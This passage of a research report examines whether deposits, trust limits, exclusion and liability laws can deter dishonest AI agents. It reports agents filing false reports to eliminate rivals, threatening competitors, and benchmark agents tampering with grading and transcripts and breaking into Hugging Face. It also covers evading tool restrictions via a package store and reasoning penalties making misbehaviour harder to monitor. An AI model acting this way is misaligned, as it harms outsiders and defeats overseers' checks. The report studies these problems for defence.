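Few small operators could lock up $376,000 to perform a $100,000 task. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes limiting how much money dishonest agents can take. It reports that blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026, so the limit must hold no matter how many of them one party controls.

AgentValve records trust as links between agents, each with a limit in dollars. A buyer can pay a seller only through a chain of links with enough unused capacity:

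1. The payment goes directly to the seller and reserves the same amount of capacity on every link in the chain.
2. If the buyer is satisfied, the capacity becomes available again, and the buyer's direct link to the seller grows by the amount of the payment.
3. If the buyer complains, the reserved capacity is gone for good.
4. If the buyer says nothing before a deadline, the capacity becomes available again but no new trust forms.

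Suppose honest agents have only two links, each worth $10, to a dishonest party. That party can create 10,000 names and use each to praise the others, but every payment from an honest buyer must cross one of the two links. Honest buyers can therefore lose at most $20 in total.

A new seller needs a first link from a "trust root", an account the system assumes to be honest. The seller pays a nonrefundable fee equal to the capacity it receives. A cheat who pays $20 for $20 of trust can therefore steal no more than $20, even by splitting the purchase among four names.

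But the limit rises as the seller does honest work. After $500 of satisfactory sales to honest buyers, the same seller could have $520 of trust and steal all of it. AgentValve caps the gain from betrayal, but the operator still faces the choice that Gatta and colleagues describe. AgentValve also relies on buyers to recognise bad work. If a seller secretly uses a cheaper model and the buyer doesn't notice, the buyer's praise increases the seller's limit.

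Dishonest buyers could use false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents, but first they must buy something from an honest seller and approve the purchase. Each complaint then uses up trust they gained that way. Zhang and colleagues prove that the damage cannot exceed a fixed multiple of what dishonest buyers have paid honest sellers. For chains of at most four links, the multiple is three.

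In tests on a graph built from 2026 Ethereum transactions, losses stayed within the limit even with 10,000 false identities. Approving a typical payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21. The tests used simulated attacks on a local copy of the software, so they don't show whether buyers would extend trust wisely in a real market.

### A person or company behind each agent

AgentValve can leave operators anonymous, as ERC-8004 does. Gatta and colleagues distinguish a protocol identity, which links an agent's actions to one another, from an economic identity, which links those actions to a person or organisation that can be held responsible for them. ERC-8004 provides only a protocol identity.

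Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting each responsible party's influence on ratings, however many accounts it has. The registry could group accounts by their source of funds or by an identity that someone has vouched for. It could also extend the ban on self-review to every account the agent's owner has funded.

AgentCity goes further by linking every agent to a human owner. A registrar records the link, which extends to any tool or agent that the original agent creates. The owner puts up the collateral, and a panel of at least five human adjudicators can order it confiscated or freeze the agent. The group of ten could use such a register to see that participants 4, 5, 6 and 7 all belong to one owner before they can fork the record. After a ban, the group could also refuse new agents from the same owner.

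A known owner can also lose more than a deposit. In the $1,000 example, an operator who leaves with the stolen money gains $700, compared with $600 from honest work. If the chance of a court making the operator repay the $700 were more than one in seven, stealing would earn less on average than honest work, even without a deposit.

That threat works only if the registrar is honest, which Ruan and Zhang assume, and the owner can pay. A culprit could register agents through a company with no assets or pay somebody else to act as the owner. A deposit partly covers that risk because the money is already locked up, so the two methods work better together. But requiring both excludes honest operators who lack either money or acceptable documents.

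An identifier also helps only where agents have to present one. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems never asked for admission.

### Whose deposit it is

An agent may control the account that holds a deposit, but the money comes from someone else. In AgentCity, the owner bears the loss, with half the confiscated money going to the system's treasury and half to an insurance pool. The owner could lose the deposit even if an outsider hijacked the agent and kept the proceeds. This risk gives owners a reason to supervise and secure their agents, whether or not it affects how the agents behave.

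Borrowing can remove this incentive. Suppose the operator in the $1,000 example borrows the whole 15% deposit, and the lender can claim only the deposit. If the operator betrays a customer and leaves, it keeps the full $700 and the lender loses $150. The deposit no longer deters the operator, although it gives the lender a reason to investigate borrowers. A lender who can also claim the operator's other assets can recover the loss from the operator, but only if it knows who the operator is and the operator still has assets to claim.

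## Whether penalties deter AI agents, 2024 to 2026

A deposit gives an agent's owner something to lose, but it changes the agent's behaviour only if the agent weighs that loss when choosing what to do. A language model has no savings, and its training may have rewarded only finished tasks, so it is an open question whether the threat of a penalty can deter it.

### How much the loss counts

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, start from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. Suppose misconduct brings a gain of *G*, which the culprit keeps in any case, and punishment takes away *L* with probability *p*. The threat deters if

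*pL* > *G*

The earlier formula for sizing deposits rearranges this condition. Both assume that a coin lost matters as much as a coin gained, which is reasonable for people but may be wrong for an agent. Let *w* be the weight an agent gives to a lost coin, compared with one unit of whatever it gains by misbehaving. The condition becomes

*wpL* > *G*

If the gain is 100 and the chance of punishment is 80%, the deposit must exceed the following amounts.

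| Weight on the loss (*w*) | Deposit needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 1,250 |
| 0.01 | 12,500 |
| 0 | no deposit is enough |

Better detection hardly helps when the weight is low. At 0.01, even certain punishment would only reduce the deposit from 12,500 to 10,000.

An operator can tell its agent to protect the deposit, which may make the agent give more weight to losing it. But this works only as far as the model follows instructions, and a model that followed them reliably would need less deterring. If the operator is the one who wants to cheat, deterrence depends on whether the operator cares about losing money, which most people do.

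### Machines that treat fines as costs

In *'Hard AI crime'*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) argue that AI can be easier to deter than to blame. They define a hard AI crime as conduct that would be criminal if a human did it, but for which the law cannot legitimately punish anyone, human or artificial. For example, a trading agent might manipulate a market despite its designer's best efforts. They propose a system of deterrence separate from criminal law. They compare such an agent to the perfectly calculating person of economic theory and expect it to respond to sanctions because it "internalises criminal sanctions as costs".

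In this report's terms, they expect *w* to be well above zero, which is plausible for a program that maximises profit after fines. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues with pricing programs that learn by trial and error. With no penalty, the programs learned to keep prices high without any explicit agreement. The experimenters then added a penalty for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew and almost vanished when it was large.

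The penalty worked because the experimenters built it into the values the programs learned from. Confiscating a deposit does not directly affect the decisions of a language model that has already finished training.

### Heavier penalties, fewer checks

Even when a penalty does influence an agent, making it heavier can weaken enforcement. Agarwal and colleagues show this with a model in which one agent, the solver, answers questions and another, the auditor, decides whether to check the answers. They assume that the solver gets an extra benefit, Ω, from a persuasive wrong answer, because ordinary training can favour plausible answers over admissions of ignorance. If the auditor checks with probability *a* and the solver loses *D* when caught, the solver does better by answering honestly when *aD* > Ω, which is Becker's condition again.

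But the auditor has incentives too. It earns *R* for catching a bad answer, loses *F* for flagging a good one, and pays a cost *c* for every check. If most answers are honest, checking mostly wastes money. The two agents' incentives balance when

share of honest answers = (*R* − *c*)/(*R* + *F*)

chance of a check = Ω/*D*

The solver's penalty, *D*, appears only in the second formula. Suppose *R* is 10, *c* is 1, *F* is 2 and Ω is 2.

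| Penalty for the solver (*D*) | Chance of a check | Share of honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 20% | 75% |
| 20 | 10% | 75% |

Making the penalty five times as heavy reduces the share of answers that are checked from half to a tenth, but does not change the share that are honest. Doubling the auditor's reward for catching a dishonest answer would raise the honest share to about 86%.

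This result depends on the auditor being free to check less. If someone else fixes the rate of checks, a heavier penalty deters more, as Becker's condition implies. The balance between cheating and checking is also unstable, so real agents may drift around it without settling. Blockchains largely avoid the problem for double votes, because one honest observer with cheap software can find them. But checking whether an agent did good work costs money every time, so the checker needs a reason to keep checking when cheating is rare.

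Agarwal and colleagues respond by changing the rewards during training. They trained a pair of agents, a solver and an auditor, to write programs and check them. Both were based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. The method reduced hallucinations, in which a model presents a wrong answer as if it were right, by up to 52% compared with the best alternatives. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, it reduced them by 32% compared with a fixed right-or-wrong reward. A solver trained without an auditor avoided mistakes by declining to answer almost everything, which made it useless.

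The penalties in this experiment are training updates, which directly change how the model behaves. Agarwal and colleagues say that an agent has an incentive when training makes a behaviour more likely, and they don't claim that the model thinks about rewards. Their results support using penalties to shape a model during training, but provide little evidence about whether a finished model would behave well to avoid losing a deposit.

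### False reports against rivals

If agents do respond to incentives, they may also turn the penalty system against each other. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulated settings:

- In a social media market, agents advertise products and compete for users' votes. The rules forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
- In a chatbot market, pairs of agents answer the same request, and the one with more votes wins. The rules forbid harmful content and violations of privacy.
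- In a fishery, agents decide how much to catch from a shared lake. The rules require sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

The two markets had 16, 32 or 64 agents, and the fishery had between 4 and 20. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and Ye and Steinhardt ran each setting eight times with different random starting values. Agents could report one another for breaking the rules. In the simplest version, a single report removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the simulation.

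Half of the agents were misaligned. In some runs, these agents had received extra training on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to the simulations, while the well-behaved agents had received the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. In other runs, the misaligned agents were ordinary models given hostile instructions, ranging from orders to win at all costs to explicit orders to abuse the reports.

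Agents misaligned by their training broke the rules more often than the good agents. In the two markets, a much larger fraction of their reports were false, although nobody had trained them to file false reports. The system removed good agents almost as fast as misaligned ones. Some of the misaligned agents wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor, which none of the good agents did. In rare cases, misaligned agents also threatened competitors or tried to recruit others to file reports.

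In the fishery, however, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. An advertiser gains from removing any competitor, but a fishing agent gains most from removing those who overfish, so accurate reports served its interests. Ye and Steinhardt take this difference as a sign that the agents were acting strategically. Agents with hostile instructions were less selective and filed many false reports in the fishery too.

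An AI model, GPT-5-mini, judged which agents had broken the rules. It agreed with a more expensive AI judge on 81% to 89% of agents, and its errors tended to be missed violations. Some of the reports it counted as false may therefore have been true, but this would not explain the large difference between the two groups.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried systems that judge an agent on its whole record instead of a single report. These systems estimate how reliable each agent is and lower that estimate by more for each further false report. Suppose, for illustration, that the first false report lowers the estimate by one point and each later one lowers it by twice as much as the last. An honest agent that makes one mistake loses 1 point, while an agent that files five false reports loses 31. With a flat one-point penalty, the second agent would lose only 5 points, which would make the two harder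 to tell apart.

The best system removed good agents at half the rate of the simplest one when both removed the same share of bad agents. No system was best in every setting. All of them share the weakness that the group has to decide how much to trust the accuser, because a complaint about a deceptive advertisement, unlike a proof of guilt, comes with no signatures that settle the matter.

The comparison also measures how well a system identifies bad agents, so a system can score well even if the threat of removal deters none of them.

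### A penalty that made things worse

Some of the best evidence on how agents respond to an expected penalty comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that would prove they had broken into a target program. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the correct flags without breaking into anything.

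The agents didn't think the simplest way of cheating would be enough, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag in an unintended way. This expectation seems to have deterred them, although as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not built such a check.

Instead, the agents looked for ways to replace the target with an easier one, alter their transcripts and tamper with the grading. These efforts led to the attack on Hugging Face. The expected penalty made the agents cheat differently, and the new method did much more harm to outsiders than handing in the flag would have.

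Agents that had already seen the flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find it in their transcripts. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look. Some also risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the group.

Wijk and colleagues describe these experiments as done for the good of the group, which suggests that the agents gave little weight to their own success. But the agents may also have had little to lose. Many had impossible tasks, and the poisoned agents already expected to be disqualified, so the threat of failure would not deter them. On either reading, an agent willing to risk its own score seems unlikely to hold back to protect its owner's deposit, unless protecting the deposit is part of its task.

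*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a similar gap between an agent's score and its owner's losses. The agent values its employer's profit, but also a score it can raise without doing useful work. Suppose an hour of useful work adds 10 to profit, and an hour of gaming a test raises the score by an amount the agent values as much as 8 of profit. The agent then chooses useful work. Now suppose there is a 50% chance of a disaster that destroys 80% of the firm's income. The hour of useful work is now worth only 6 on average, but the score is unaffected, so the agent switches to gaming the test.

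The risk of disaster grows as more agents misbehave, but each agent ignores its own effect on that risk because the effect is tiny. The prospect of a shared loss therefore encourages the behaviour that causes it. Market prices discourage that behaviour, since useful AI work becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. Pinter's model predicted little misuse when he used parameter values that leading language models had suggested as plausible, though he presents this result as exploratory. Whether an agent loses its deposit depends on its own conduct, unlike a shared disaster, but this makes no difference to the agent if its score leaves the deposit out.

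### What the incident record can tell

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compares 18 documented incidents involving AI agents with 11 families of theories from criminology and related fields. The incidents include the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins and tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In one case, agents invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

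Deterrence is one of the 11 families, but it is not among the three that fit the record best. Those three look mainly at the agent's surroundings:

- One asks whether a capable guardian stood between a likely offender and a suitable target.
- Another asks how organisations come to accept warning signs as normal.
- The last asks whether someone faced pressure to reach a goal without a legitimate way to do so.

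The impossible tasks in July closely fit the last of these. Lemieux and Abouzeid's remedy for it includes giving the agent an approved way out, such as stopping and reporting that a task cannot be done. This would reduce *G*, the gain from cheating, in the deterrence condition, and would work even if the agent ignored every threat. An agent that could earn full credit by correctly reporting an impossible task would have much less reason to tamper with the scorer.

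The three theories are also easier to match to incident reports, regardless of how agents think, because they describe settings and don't require anyone to establish what an agent fears or wants. This doesn't show that threats fail, because an agent restrained by a threat would have caused no incident and would be missing from the record. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that their cases come only from observed and disclosed departures, and they do not present the comparison as a test of what caused those departures.

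### Excluding, restricting and retraining

Exclusion works even when *w* is zero. If the group of ten stops counting participant 4's votes, the agent behind that key can no longer help to fork the record. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, reaches the same conclusion about agents without lasting memory. Such an agent may not remember a punishment from one round to the next and so cannot learn from it, which means the system has to block its access. It could still respond to a threat in its current instructions. Johnson's design includes penalties that grow with repeated offences, but his simulation of 100 agents never triggered them.

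A milder option is to keep the agent but limit what it can do. Idowu and colleagues suggest closing its communication channels, taking away tools or shared memory, or restricting it to low-value business. These limits also don't depend on the agent fearing punishment. But someone must control the tools, and the agents in July got around OpenAI's restrictions by using a package store as a message board.

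Exclusion and restrictions apply to a particular identity, and a developer can blur an AI agent's identity more easily than a person can blur their own. Idowu and colleagues imagine a banned "Model A" returning as "Model A.1" with 1% of its internal values changed. There is no agreed rule for when a modified model counts as a new agent. Banning every related model may shut out honest operators, but banning only exact copies would let developers evade the ban by making small changes.

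Retraining is meant to change the model itself, so one successful update can improve every copy that runs the new version. But training can penalise only what the trainers notice. Lemieux and Abouzeid point to experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made its later reasoning harder to monitor. Such a penalty can remove the written evidence of bad intentions and leave the conduct in place. Criminologists use the term "restrictive deterrence" for a similar response in people, when offenders react to enforcement by offending less often or more carefully.

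### Making companies pay

Operators and developers do have money and freedom to lose, which is why some US senators want penalties to fall on them. On 1 October 2026, according to a release by Senator Josh Hawley that Targeted News Service carried, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would cover two groups, as MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains:

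- Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.
- Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either group from committing or attempting hacking offences.

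The bill builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law already lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, but it generally requires someone to have accessed a computer intentionally. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, notes that intent is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. The agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue, fine or imprison it. The bill would focus more on how careful the company was and less on what it intended.

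In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley predicts that developers who knew they were liable would give more attention to how they train their agents. The developer's calculation differs from Becker's because the developer is choosing how much to spend on prevention, not whether to commit an offence. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and reduces the chance of a break-in from 5% to 1%, and a court would make the developer pay damages for half of all break-ins. The safeguard would save the developer an average of $2 million if damages were $100 million, and $20 million if they were $1 billion, so it would be worth its cost only in the second case.

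Companies can pass some of this risk on. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers has changed its contracts to make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes by its AI. A prison sentence is harder to pass on, and Murphy says the bill would expose the heads of AI companies to one.

Liability could also make break-ins harder to discover. Much of what investigators know about the July agents comes from records that OpenAI chose to share. Wijk and colleagues write that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. If a company's records could help convict its executives, the company might keep fewer records or not share them. As in the auditing model, a larger penalty may come with a smaller chance of detection. Mandatory disclosure could limit this effect, though the company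 would still decide what to record unless the law specified that too.

*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports a similar split in emphasis at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Hawley focused on liability, while Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked for more public information about what AI systems can do, how well safeguards work and what goes wrong. Painter also warned that agents now act too fast and too often for people to supervise them in detail. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

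Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November 2026, when Dickinson Wright published its analysis, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. Two lawsuits against OpenAI are testing what existing law can do. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

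Even if it passes, the bill appears to cover only hacking. If participant 4 approved two payments with the same money or persuaded the others to pay a fraudulent invoice, the companies would probably have to rely on their contracts or on other laws.

| Measure | Agents it can reach | Agents it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening the agent | those whose goals include the loss, such as a program that maximises profit after fines | those that ignore the loss or expect to fail anyway |
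| Excluding the agent | those that need the group's permission to act | intruders, and culprits that return under new names |
| Restricting its tools | those whose tools someone else controls | those that find another route |
| Retraining the model | every copy that runs the new version | old copies, and misconduct that the trainers don't notice |
| Penalising the operator | those with a known operator who can pay | those with an anonymous or penniless operator |
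| Penalising the developer | those built on a model whose developer the courts can reach | those whose developer took reasonable care or is beyond the courts' reach |

An anonymous operator who runs an old copy of a freely downloadable model can avoid having it retrained and, in practice, can avoid liability. The group of ten could still refuse to count that agent's votes or require a deposit before admitting it, but a deposit helps only if the operator can control what the agent does.
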